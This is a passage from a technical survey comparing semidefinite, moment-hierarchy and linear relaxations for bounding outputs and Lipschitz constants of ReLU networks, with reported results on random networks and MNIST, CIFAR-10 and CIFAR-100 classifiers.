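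For example, a network with 100 variables in ten layers of ten, counting the input as a layer, has nine cliques of 20 variables. At order two, each clique has a moment matrix with 231 rows. Together, these matrices have at most 95,634 distinct entries, about 2% of the number in the full moment matrix.

At order one, the sparse hierarchy is the layer-based splitting of Batten and colleagues, which does not change the bound of the basic relaxation. DeepSDP can split its large matrix inequality without loss because a positive semidefinite matrix with this pattern of nonzero blocks is always a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only one clique. At order two, the sparse program can give a weaker bound than the full one, but the sparse bounds still converge to the true maximum as the order grows.

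The saving disappears if DeepSDP includes all its coupling constraints, because they put the whole network into one clique. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave them out for this reason. Layer cliques also save little in wide networks. With one hidden layer, even the smallest possible cliques each contain all the inputs and one neuron, so with 784 inputs each order-two matrix would still have 309,291 rows.

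### Second-order constraints on a few variables

Chen and colleagues' sublevel hierarchy gives relaxations between order one and order two by adding order-two moment and localising matrices for small subsets of the variables to the order-one program. The user chooses the number of variables in each subset (the *level*) and the number of subsets per constraint (the *depth*). Level 0 is the Shor relaxation. At level 8, each added moment matrix has 45 rows, regardless of the size of the network.

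It is unclear how best to choose the subsets. Chen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two maximum-cut problems, and random selection gave the best bound most often. For neural networks, they took neighbouring variables in numerical order.

The tests on output bounds used random networks with one hidden layer and as many neurons as inputs. Each input ranged over an interval of half-width ε, and each constraint had one subset. The true maximum was not always known, so the table compares the bounds with the best known value.

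| Inputs and neurons | ε | Best known value | Shor bound | Level-8 bound | Shor time (s) | Level-8 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 0.01 | 1.83 |
| 20 + 20 | 10 | 9.24 | 16.48 | 15.48 | 0.60 | 67.3 |
| 50 + 50 | 10 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 69.92 | 81.6 | 333 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.79 | 46.1 |
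| 50 + 50 | 0.1 | 0.614 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 106 | 206 |

On the smallest network, each clique contains five inputs and one neuron. A subset covers the whole clique, so the level-8 program is the complete second-order sparse relaxation. For ε = 10, it closed 87.5% of the gap between the Shor bound and the best known value. With 50 neurons, it closed only 8% of the gap for ε = 10 and 2% for ε = 0.1. Each subset then contains only eight of the 51 variables in a clique, so these figures do not measure how tight the full second-order relaxation would be. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because the best known values are below the true maximum.

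The second-order constraints closed less of the gap for small input boxes, which Chen and colleagues describe as the harder case. But on the larger networks, the Shor bound for these boxes was already much closer to the best known value.

### A direct comparison with DeepSDP

Newton and Papachristodoulou compared their sparse programs with DeepSDP on deep, narrow ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights. They tested one version with constant multipliers and one with degree-two multipliers, and solved all the programs with MOSEK on a four-core computer.

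The clearest gain in accuracy came from a network with two inputs (each between 5 and 15), eight layers of eight neurons and two outputs. The cliques contain at most 16 variables, so the order-two matrices have at most 153 rows, compared with 2,278 without sparsity. The resulting polygon was close to the true output set, while DeepSDP's was much larger. Newton and Papachristodoulou show the sets only as plots and give no exact figure for the improvement.

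They state that their version with constant multipliers would be as accurate as DeepSDP. This cannot be true of the program as printed, which describes the input box by the linear inequalities x ≥ l and x ≤ u. With constant multipliers, the certificate then contains no squared inputs, so the multipliers of the first layer's ReLU equations must be zero, and then so must those of each later layer. The implementation presumably multiplied the two inequalities together, as DeepSDP does. If the two programs did give the same bound, coupling constraints cannot have contributed to DeepSDP's result, because the sparse program has none.

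The running-time experiments used increasingly large networks until each method took more than 1,000 seconds. With constant multipliers, the sparse program handled deeper networks than DeepSDP, and wider ones when the depth was fixed at 100 layers. With degree-two multipliers, it took longer than DeepSDP on networks with two neurons per layer and scaled poorly on networks with eight.

The experiments on sigmoid and tanh networks had no DeepSDP results and used interval arithmetic for comparison instead. The sparse program tightly bounded the outputs of a random network with ten layers of 50 sigmoid neurons. But this network sent all inputs to almost the same output, so it is a poor model of a trained classifier.

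### Bounds on Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change, so these bounds are not comparable with the output bounds above. The experiments here measure input changes by the largest change in any coordinate, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, replace the derivative of each activation function by a variable between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise becomes a polynomial whose degree equals the number of weight matrices. After rescaling all variables to [0, 1], they look for nonnegative constants c for which

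λ − p = Σ c·(product of factors wⱼ and 1 − wⱼ).

Each product is nonnegative on the cube, so this proves p ≤ λ. The unknowns are numbers instead of matrices, so the search is a linear program. Krivine's theorem guarantees convergence as the degree of the products grows.

In general, such a certificate cannot be exact when the maximum lies inside the cube, because all the products are positive there. But the polynomial p is affine in each variable separately, so its maximum lies at a corner, and the hierarchy is exact at degree n, the number of variables. At that degree, λ − p is a weighted sum of products, one for each corner, that equal 1 at their own corner and 0 at the others. However, there are 2ⁿ such products, and even low degrees require many coefficients. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million at degree two and 930 million at degree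 three.

They reduce these numbers with cliques that follow the connections of the network. Each clique contains one neuron of the last hidden layer and everything with a path to it. The method therefore benefits from removing weights. On a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, they deleted 95% of the weights without losing accuracy, and then bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8:

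| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 691.5 |
| Shor relaxation | 98.8 |
| Linear program, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Linear program, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| Largest value found by sampling (lower bound) | 84.2 |

The true constant of this network therefore lies between 84.2 and 88.3.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) described the derivative of ReLU exactly in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*. They used the switch variable a from Wang, Jha and Dvijotham's description of ReLU, where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The chain rule can fail for functions with kinks, so they first proved that the maximum over these variables is still a valid Lipschitz constant.

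The relaxation treats the pre-activations as separate variables, so almost every constraint involves only two variables and can have an order-two moment matrix with six rows. The equations that connect pre-activations to inputs contain many variables, so the relaxation imposes them only at order one, through a moment matrix for the whole network. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the program has one matrix with 2,569 rows and 1,284 matrices with six rows each.

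The method outperformed the linear programs on denser networks. For a random network with 80 inputs and 80 neurons, at the densest setting in the main comparison, it gave an upper bound of 2.68 in 9.8 seconds. The degree-three linear program gave 4.68 in 71.5 seconds, and the degree-four program ran out of memory. The best lower bound from sampling was 1.86. On the sparsest network in the same comparison, the degree-four program gave a slightly tighter bound than the method (1.43 against 1.45) but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

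With two hidden layers, the objective is cubic and needs additional matrices. For a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, a first-order version gave a bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds at the densest setting. The degree-three linear program gave a bound of 3.57 in 6 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also bounded the score for one label of a trained digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

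| Input region | Sampling (lower bound) | Partial second order | Shor relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input between −10 and 10 | 9.69 | 14.56 (12,246 s) | 17.85 (2,869 s) |
| Within 0.1 of a fixed point | 8.20 | 12.70 (20,596 s) | 16.07 (4,217 s) |

The second-order constraints closed about two fifths of the gap between the Shor bound and the sampled value, but took four to five times as long to run. The degree-three linear program ran out of memory on this network.

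Lipschitz bounds can certify many images at once. If the correct label's score exceeds a wrong label's by more than ε times the Lipschitz constant of the score difference, no change of up to ε per pixel can reverse their order. Ten labels form 45 pairs, so 45 programs were enough to check all 10,000 test images. The resulting bounds certified 67.6% of the images at ε = 0.1, compared with 65% for the earlier one-hidden-layer method of Raghunathan and colleagues.

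The later sublevel experiments showed the same pattern as the output bounds. With 5 or 10 neurons and inputs between −10 and 10, level 8 matched the best known Lipschitz constant. With 40 neurons, it lowered the Shor bound only from 9.07 to 8.78, compared with a best known value of 7.40, and increased the time from 33 to 334 seconds.

### Smaller cones instead of larger matrices

More recent work uses polynomial optimisation on special classes of networks. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) is one example, and the 2026 theorem on networks whose neurons share few inputs concerns the second order. For ordinary classifiers, the main obstacle is that even the first order is expensive. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, therefore weaken the semidefinite condition instead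 of enlarging the matrix. They require only that selected 2×2 blocks of V be positive semidefinite, which means

V[aa]·V[bb] ≥ V[ab]².

A solver can treat these conditions as second-order cone constraints, which take much less computation than a single condition on the whole matrix. To make up for the lost tightness, the relaxation also includes the convex hull of each ReLU and selected products of the variables' bound constraints.

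In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2 and the Shor bound is 2.41. Replacing V ⪰ 0 with the weaker condition that every 2×2 block of V is positive semidefinite raises the bound to 4, no better than interval arithmetic. Adding the triangle inequalities to this weaker condition lowers the bound to 3.

The products (1 − x₁)z₁ ≥ 0 and (1 + x₂)(2 − z₁) ≥ 0 lower it further. They give V[x₁z₁] ≤ V[z₁] and V[x₂z₁] ≤ 2 − V[z₁] + 2V[x₂]. By the ReLU equation, V[z₁z₁] is the sum of the two left sides, so it is at most 2 + 2V[x₂]. In the same way, V[z₂z₂] is at most 2 − 2V[x₂]. The 2×2 blocks then imply

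V[z₁]² + V[z₂]² ≤ 4,

so V[z₁] + V[z₂] is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83. This is tighter than the triangle relaxation's bound of 3, and it needs no semidefinite matrix with more than two rows.

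## Computed comparisons on small random networks

The theory so far shows which constraints can tighten a bound, but not by how much on a typical network. Fazlyab and colleagues measured the improvement on small networks with random weights.

### Bounds and running times by depth

Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each depth from one to five hidden layers. Each network had ten inputs, one output and ReLU neurons in its hidden layers, with weights and biases drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The task was to bound the largest output when each input could differ from 1 by at most 0.2. They computed the true maximum with a mixed-integer program where they could, and compared it with three upper bounds: DeepSDP, the Shor relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter. The table gives the averages, with running times in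 brackets.

| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Shor | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.82 s) | 1.13 (0.55 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26.0 s) | 2.52 (8.26 s) | 2.74 (4.71 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | unknown | 11.08 (34.2 s) | 12.21 (31.2 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | unknown | 47.74 (79.0 s) | 54.15 (94.7 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | unknown | 218.8 (165 s) | 266.3 (208 s) | 3004.9 |

The average bounds rank in the same order at every depth. DeepSDP's average bound is 1% below the Shor relaxation's with one hidden layer, 8% below with two and 18% below with five. With two layers, the average bound is 24% above the true maximum for DeepSDP and 34% above it for the Shor relaxation, so DeepSDP removes a little under a third of the Shor relaxation's gap.

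DeepSDP took longer than the Shor relaxation on networks with up to three layers and less time on deeper ones. The linear relaxation took almost no time. Its bounds may be looser than the best ones the triangle relaxation can give, because Wong and Kolter's method can compute a valid but possibly weaker bound from a feasible point of the dual program instead of solving the linear program.

DeepSDP's advantage over the Shor relaxation is largest where the true maximum is unknown. From two layers to five, DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with each extra layer. Part of this growth may reflect growth in the true maximum, since random weights can amplify differences between inputs. The true maximum rose by a factor of 1.9 between one layer and two. If it kept growing at that rate, it would be about 14 with five layers, and DeepSDP's bound would be about 15 times too high. Two values are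 a weak basis for extrapolation, but they suggest that the DeepSDP and Shor bounds are much closer to each other than to the true maximum.

Random networks also differ from trained ones. Training makes the weights depend on each other and can change how many neurons switch and how strongly the network reacts to small input changes. The percentages in the table therefore don't carry over to classifiers, although the test compares the methods on identical problems. Fazlyab and colleagues do not state how many neurons each layer had, so the test can't be repeated exactly.

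### Pictures of the output set

Fazlyab and colleagues plotted the output sets of networks with two inputs and two outputs, and compared them with the enclosing polygons from DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and both inputs were within 0.1 of 1. DeepSDP's polygon was tighter than the Shor polygon, especially on the deeper networks. In an earlier version of their paper, they show similar plots for up to ten hidden layers and attribute the improvement to coupling.

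DeepSDP also computed reachable sets for a trained controller network with two inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. The network steered a simulated system with two state variables, and two extra ReLU layers kept its output between −1 and 1. DeepSDP enclosed the states that the system could reach in one step from the square where both variables lie between −0.65 and 0.65. The enclosing polygon lay inside the square, which proves that the system never leaves the square once inside. This was the largest such square found, although the system's limits allowed both variables to range from −5 to 5.

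### What coupling contributes

To test coupling separately, Fazlyab and colleagues used random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer. They enclosed the output set in a six-sided polygon, both with and without constraints that couple pairs of neurons. Coupling tightened the polygon, mainly on deep networks, and only coupling across layers made a difference. They concluded that the constraints for most pairs are redundant and left open how to choose the useful pairs in advance.

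The table of bounds fits this finding. With one hidden layer, the Shor relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues has no activation limits, and DeepSDP adds only coupling within the layer and free signs for some multipliers. The two averages differ by 0.01. A second layer makes coupling across layers possible, and the difference grows to 8%.

Coupling within a layer is not useless in principle, however. Take two neurons with the same pre-activation x, which lies between −1 and 1, and let the output be z₁ − z₂, which is always 0. With only the basic constraints, the Shor bound is ½. It is attained when x⃗ is a unit vector perpendicular to e, z⃗₁ is at the top of its sphere and z⃗₂ is zero. The coupling constraint becomes

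−V[(z₁ − z₂)²] ≥ 0,

which forces the two vectors to be equal and lowers the bound to 0. Random weights rarely produce two nearly identical neurons, which may be why the experiments showed no benefit. Training could produce them more often.

A similar example shows how coupling works across layers. Let z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, z₁), with x again between −1 and 1. The output z₂ − z₁ is always 0, but the bound depends on which constraints accompany the basic ones:

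| Additional constraints | Bound on z₂ − z₁ |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Coupling between the two neurons | 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385 |
| Activation limits 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1, as in the Shor relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues | 1/8 |
| A free sign for ν₂, as in DeepSDP, because the second neuron is never inactive | 0 |

To derive the value with coupling, let r⃗ = z⃗₁ − x⃗ and g⃗ = z⃗₂ − z⃗₁. The ReLU equations and the coupling constraint become

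z⃗₁·r⃗ = 0, z⃗₁·g⃗ = −|g⃗|² and r⃗·g⃗ ≥ |g⃗|².

Let A = |z⃗₁|². Since |x⃗| is at most 1, |r⃗|² is at most 1 − A. For A ≥ ½, the height of g⃗ is then at most A√(1 − A), which is largest at A = 2/3. For A < ½, the height is at most 0.354.

In this example, coupling helps, but the activation limits help more, and the free sign makes the bound exact. The experiment with five depths did not vary these features separately, so the 18% advantage at five layers cannot be attributed to coupling alone.

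### Splitting the matrix into blocks

Coupling all pairs takes too much computation even for medium-sized networks. Without coupling, the layer cliques described earlier also determine which entries of DeepSDP's matrix M can be nonzero. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) studied this sparsity pattern in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*.

This pattern is *chordal*, which matters because the lossless split into one positive semidefinite matrix per clique works for every chordal pattern. The pattern's graph has a node for each row of the matrix and an edge for each nonzero entry off the diagonal. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle.

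Without shortcuts this can fail. The matrix with rows

(√2, 1, 0, −1),

(1, √2, 1, 0),

(0, 1, √2, 1),

(−1, 0, 1, √2)

is positive semidefinite, and its graph is a ring of four nodes. Suppose it were a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each pair of neighbours. Each would have ±1 off the diagonal, so its two diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 2. The four matrices together would need a diagonal sum of at least 8, but the original has only 4√2 ≈ 5.66.

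DeepSDP's matrix can contain such a ring. A specification like ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖ links the input to the last hidden layer and so closes the chain of layers. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Parametric Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, restore the chordal pattern by including the last hidden layer in every block. Without coupling, block k contains

xᵏ⁻¹, xᵏ, xᴸ and the constant 1, for k = 1, …, L − 1.

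M ⪯ 0 provably holds exactly when M is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices confined to these blocks, so the split leaves the bound unchanged.

For a network with two inputs and 50 hidden layers of ten neurons, M has 503 rows, while each block has at most 31. The time for standard matrix operations grows with the cube of the number of rows, so operations on all 49 blocks take about 1% of the arithmetic needed for M. The actual reduction is smaller because the solver also needs many extra equations to make the blocks add up to M.

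The method also allows some coupling. It numbers the hidden neurons from the first layer to the last and couples two neurons if their numbers differ by at most β. Setting β = 0 removes all coupling, and a large enough β restores the full DeepSDP program. Each increase of β by one adds at most one row to a block. The split is exact for any fixed β, but raising β changes the program and can tighten its bound.

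A further split divides every block except the first and last into a matrix for xᵏ⁻¹, xᵏ and 1 and a smaller one for xᴸ and 1. This could loosen the bound, because it forces the entries that link xᴸ to xᵏ⁻¹ and xᵏ to be zero in each of these blocks. Xue and colleagues argue that the split loses nothing because M has no such entries, but neighbouring blocks overlap, so these entries can be nonzero in individual blocks and still cancel in the sum.

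This problem does not arise for a half-space specification cᵀf(x) ≤ d, because the layers then form a chain instead of a ring, and matrices for consecutive layers are enough. For specifications that link input and output, the chordal theorem does not guarantee equality, and a later version of the paper states equality only as a conjecture.

### Measured times with and without the split

Xue and colleagues compared the running times on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and layers of 10 or 20 neurons. The networks had 5 to 50 hidden layers according to the text, but 10 to 100 according to the plot's caption. Each program computed an ellipsoid around the output set for inputs within 0.5 of 1, with β between 0 and 7. They used MOSEK on machines with 80 cores and 692 GB of memory.

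The version with both splits was consistently the fastest, and its lead grew with depth. DeepSDP without a split was competitive at β = 0 but slowed sharply as β increased. Both split versions slowed more gradually. Xue and colleagues report these times only as curves, which show how the versions rank but not precise speed-up factors.

DeepSDP's solve time also depended on the formulation passed to the solver. Solving the dual was often more than ten times as fast as solving the original. The dual amounts to a Shor relaxation with DeepSDP's constraints. It is probably faster because it has roughly one equation for each multiplier, while the original has one for each distinct entry of M, or 126,756 equations when M has 503 rows. The split versions did not benefit, probably because of their extra equations. A difference in solve time between DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation can therefore reflect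 the formulation as much as the method.

The test of how β affects accuracy used networks with ten hidden layers of 10 or 20 neurons. The centre and shape of an ellipsoid were chosen from 100,000 sampled outputs, and DeepSDP then minimised its size. The ellipsoid became tighter as β increased.

The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so this rule selects pairs somewhat arbitrarily. With ten neurons per layer and β = 7, it couples 42 of the 45 pairs within each layer but only 28 of the 100 pairs between consecutive layers. If coupling within layers is as redundant as Fazlyab and colleagues found, a rule that favoured pairs between layers might give tighter bounds with the same number of multipliers.

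The later version of the paper drops coupling and describes it as invalid in the footnote discussed earlier. That objection does not apply to these ReLU experiments, so the results with β > 0 remain valid. The later experiments used trained controllers for balancing a pole on a cart, and DeepSDP without the split ran out of memory.

### Reruns by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison of DeepSDP with the Shor relaxation on the same random networks. Newton and Papachristodoulou ran DeepSDP in their 2022 experiments but not the Shor relaxation. Zhang and colleagues compared their doubly nonnegative relaxation with the Shor relaxation as a baseline, on networks with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but did not include DeepSDP.

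Newton and Papachristodoulou remark that their program without coupling would match DeepSDP on a deep random network. This conflicts with the finding that coupling helps most on such networks. The two groups used different inputs, between 5 and 15 in one case and close to 1 in the other, and DeepSDP may have run without coupling in the later test. Running both programs with identical activation limits, with and without coupling, would settle the question.

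## Tests on trained image classifiers

A loose upper bound can still be enough to verify a trained classifier's prediction, because verification only needs to show that no wrong label's score overtakes the correct one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. An attack gives an upper limit on certified accuracy, because no sound verifier can certify an image on which an attack succeeds. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which performs gradient ascent and moves the image back into the allowed set after every step.

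### Three digit classifiers in 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the Shor relaxation on three classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1 and used the same 1,000 test images for every method. The table gives the certified percentages.

| Network | Withstood PGD | Shor | Triangle relaxation | Earlier gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
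| One hidden layer of 500, trained with the gradient bound | 85 | 80 | 3 | 65 |
| One hidden layer of 500, trained with a linear relaxation | 82 | 80 | 78 | 7 |
| Hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50, trained on attacked images | 91 | 82 | 0 | not applicable |

The triangle relaxation and the gradient bound each worked well only on the network whose training had optimised a bound of that kind. The Shor relaxation certified at least 80% of images on all three networks, although none of the training methods had used it. On the deepest network, 9% of the images withstood the attack but remained uncertified. Some of them may not be robust. After the attack, the correct label's score led by an average of 1.2 on uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on certified ones.

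With MOSEK on a four-core processor, the semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes per example and the linear one about 5 minutes. These running times ruled out convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image and typically have thousands of neurons.

### Bounding the dual by an eigenvalue

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, avoided the matrix inequality by turning the dual into an eigenvalue problem. They first rescale all inputs and activations so that their known limits become −1 and 1. Let v contain the number 1 and the N rescaled values. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is

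k + ½vᵀHv,

where the constant k and the symmetric matrix H depend affinely on the multipliers. On every run of the network, the Lagrangian is at least as large as the objective, and no entry of v is larger than 1 in absolute value.

Now take nonnegative numbers κ₀, …, κ_N, and let D be the diagonal matrix containing them. If D − H ⪰ 0, then

vᵀHv ≤ Σ κᵢvᵢ² ≤ Σ κᵢ,

so the objective is at most k + ½Σκᵢ. If D − H has a negative smallest eigenvalue −μ, adding μ to every κᵢ makes the matrix positive semidefinite. This raises the bound by ½(N + 1)μ. Any nonnegative multipliers therefore give a valid bound, and the only remaining constraints are the signs.

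In the example y = max(0, x) with x between −5 and 1, interval arithmetic gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, so the rescaled output is q = 2y − 1. If all the multipliers of the network's constraints are zero, the Lagrangian is y itself, or ½ + ½q. The only nonzero entries of H are the two that link 1 and q, both equal to ½, so its largest eigenvalue is ½. Starting from κ = 0, one must add ½ to each of the three κᵢ, which gives the bound ½ + ¾ = 1.25. Setting κᵢ to ½ for 1 and q, and to 0 for x, gives the exact bound, 1. Dathathri and colleagues start their algorithm from the best κ for zero multipliers, which reproduces the bound implied by the activation limits alone.

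The algorithm then improves the multipliers with gradient steps, resetting any negative ones to zero. The direction of each step depends on the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of D − H. The Lanczos method approximates this eigenvector using only matrix-vector products, so the matrix never has to be stored. Each product requires about as much work as a few passes through the network, which a graphics processor performs quickly. An interior-point solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. The new method's memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

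One can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. For the final bound, Dathathri and colleagues compute the eigenvalue by a full decomposition, because an approximation could make μ too small. The full decomposition takes about 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds per step for Lanczos.

### Certified accuracy on convolutional networks

The tests used 500 images per network, from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. None of the networks in the following table was trained to be easier to verify.

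| Network | ε | Withstood PGD | First-order semidefinite | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional, about 10,000 activations | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, about 10,000 activations | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
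| CIFAR-10, convolutional, about 20,000 activations | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

Each instance took up to 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones.

Certified accuracy rose from 82% to 91% on the 2018 network, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the gain to tighter activation limits, which they computed with linear bounds instead of interval arithmetic. The new solver cannot explain the gain, because its bounds were slightly worse than MOSEK's on a small sample of matching problems.

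The linear results also changed, for less clear reasons. On the network trained with the gradient bound, the triangle relaxation certified 3% of the images in 2018 and 39.5% in 2020. Interval arithmetic already gives exact activation limits for a single hidden layer, so better limits cannot be the cause. The results may differ because only the later test kept the perturbed pixels within the range from black to white. It is therefore safer to compare results within each study than between the two.

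The semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the attack limit and the certified accuracy was 13 percentage points with 10,000 activations and 31 with 20,000. The gap was wider still in preliminary experiments on larger networks. The memory problem was solved, but the relaxation or the optimisation no longer gave tight enough bounds.

The same solver handles specifications that are quadratic in the output, which linear methods must first approximate. Dathathri and colleagues applied it to a network that generates images of digits from a short code, and bounded the squared distance between the generated image and the original. The solver certified half of the test cases for code perturbations about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

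### One program for all classes

With a hundred classes, checking each wrong label separately takes 99 programs per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. Each wrong label j gets a variable βⱼ that is 0 or 1, and the βⱼ add up to 1. The program maximises

Σ βⱼ(score of j) − (score of the correct label),

so the best choice of β selects the most dangerous label. The products of βⱼ with the activations are quadratic and fit into the Shor relaxation, which needs only one extra row per label in the matrix for the last layers. Without further constraints, the combined bound can't be tighter than the worst of the separate bounds, because setting one βⱼ to 1 recovers the program for that label.

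Boyer and colleagues add constraints on these products to tighten the bound. They also replace always-active neurons with linear functions of earlier layers. This makes the matrices smaller but creates products between distant layers, which have no entries in the layer-based matrices. They replace these products with linear bounds, which loosens the overall bound somewhat.

They compared the new program with the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues, and with Lan and colleagues' extension of it, which adds products of constraints. All methods used MOSEK. The table gives the number of correctly classified images that each method certified, with the average time per image in brackets.

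| Network | ε | One program for all labels | Layer-based | Layer-based with 10% of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100 neurons | 0.026 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 neurons | 0.015 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.001 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

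With a hundred classes, the new program took 35 minutes per image, while the separate programs took 20 hours or more. With ten classes, the layer-based relaxation was the fastest, and on the narrower network it also certified more images. The new program's better result on the wider network may come from the product constraints, since it included 60% of them there. The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about useful classifiers, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. Boyer and colleagues do not list an attack limit alongside these results, so readers cannot tell how many of the uncertified images were vulnerable.

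### Putting a ball constraint into linear bounds

The tests so far let every pixel change independently. If we instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the input set is a ball, and semidefinite programming has a clearer advantage.

Linear bound propagation starts by writing the margin, the correct label's score minus a wrong label's, as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces that layer's ReLUs with linear bounds, which gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the previous layer, and repeats this back to the input. The final lower bound is gᵀx + h, and its minimum over a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ is gᵀx̂ + h − ρ|g|. If this is positive, the margin is positive for every allowed input. The α-CROWN method also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds, but its bounds have to hold on a box that encloses the ball, which makes them looser.

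SDP-CROWN, the 2025 method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps the slopes and computes a better constant. Suppose the pre-activations s of a layer lie in a ball with centre ŝ and radius ρ, and we want a bound of the form

cᵀmax(0, s) ≥ gᵀs + h.

For any ω > 0, the term ½ω(|s − ŝ|² − ρ²) is at most zero on the ball. Adding it to cᵀmax(0, s) − gᵀs therefore gives a lower bound on that difference. The new expression is a sum of separate functions of the individual sᵢ, so one can minimise each of them by hand. The result is

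h = −½ω(ρ² − |ŝ|²) − |φ|²/(2ω),

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − ωŝᵢ, gᵢ + ωŝᵢ, 0).

This is the S-procedure with a single multiplier. Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from a semidefinite relaxation. The multiplier ω links all the neurons, because the ball limits the sum of their squared deviations and so they cannot all reach their extremes together. This link comes from the shape of the set and is separate from DeepSDP's coupling constraints. The multiplier adds one parameter per layer, whereas the number of unknowns in a full semidefinite relaxation grows with the square of the layer's width.

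The SDP-CROWN paper tested its method on 200 images for each of nine networks, all retrained to have small Lipschitz constants. The table shows results for four of them. β-CROWN adds branching to α-CROWN, splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. The last column uses only the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Radius | Withstood PGD | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
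|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons, far more than direct semidefinite solvers can handle. But much of the success on these networks comes from their training, as the last column shows. On the large MNIST network, SDP-CROWN added only 2.5 percentage points to a bound that takes about a second to compute.

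The fully connected network was small enough to run a low-rank solver on the full Shor relaxation. This certified 53% of the images, nearly reaching the 54% upper bound set by attacks, but took 0.3 hours per image, about 400 times as long as SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN therefore retains only part of the tightness of the relaxation it is derived from.

### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

Much of that loss arises between layers. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix usually produces a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a larger ball or in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes.

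If two neurons have pre-activations s₁ = x₁ and s₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where (x₁, x₂) lies in the unit disc, then s₂ − s₁ is at most 0.1. But the input (1, 0) gives (s₁, s₂) = (1, 1), and any axis-aligned ellipse centred at the origin that contains (1, 1) also contains (−1, 1), where the difference is 2, which is 20 times the true maximum.

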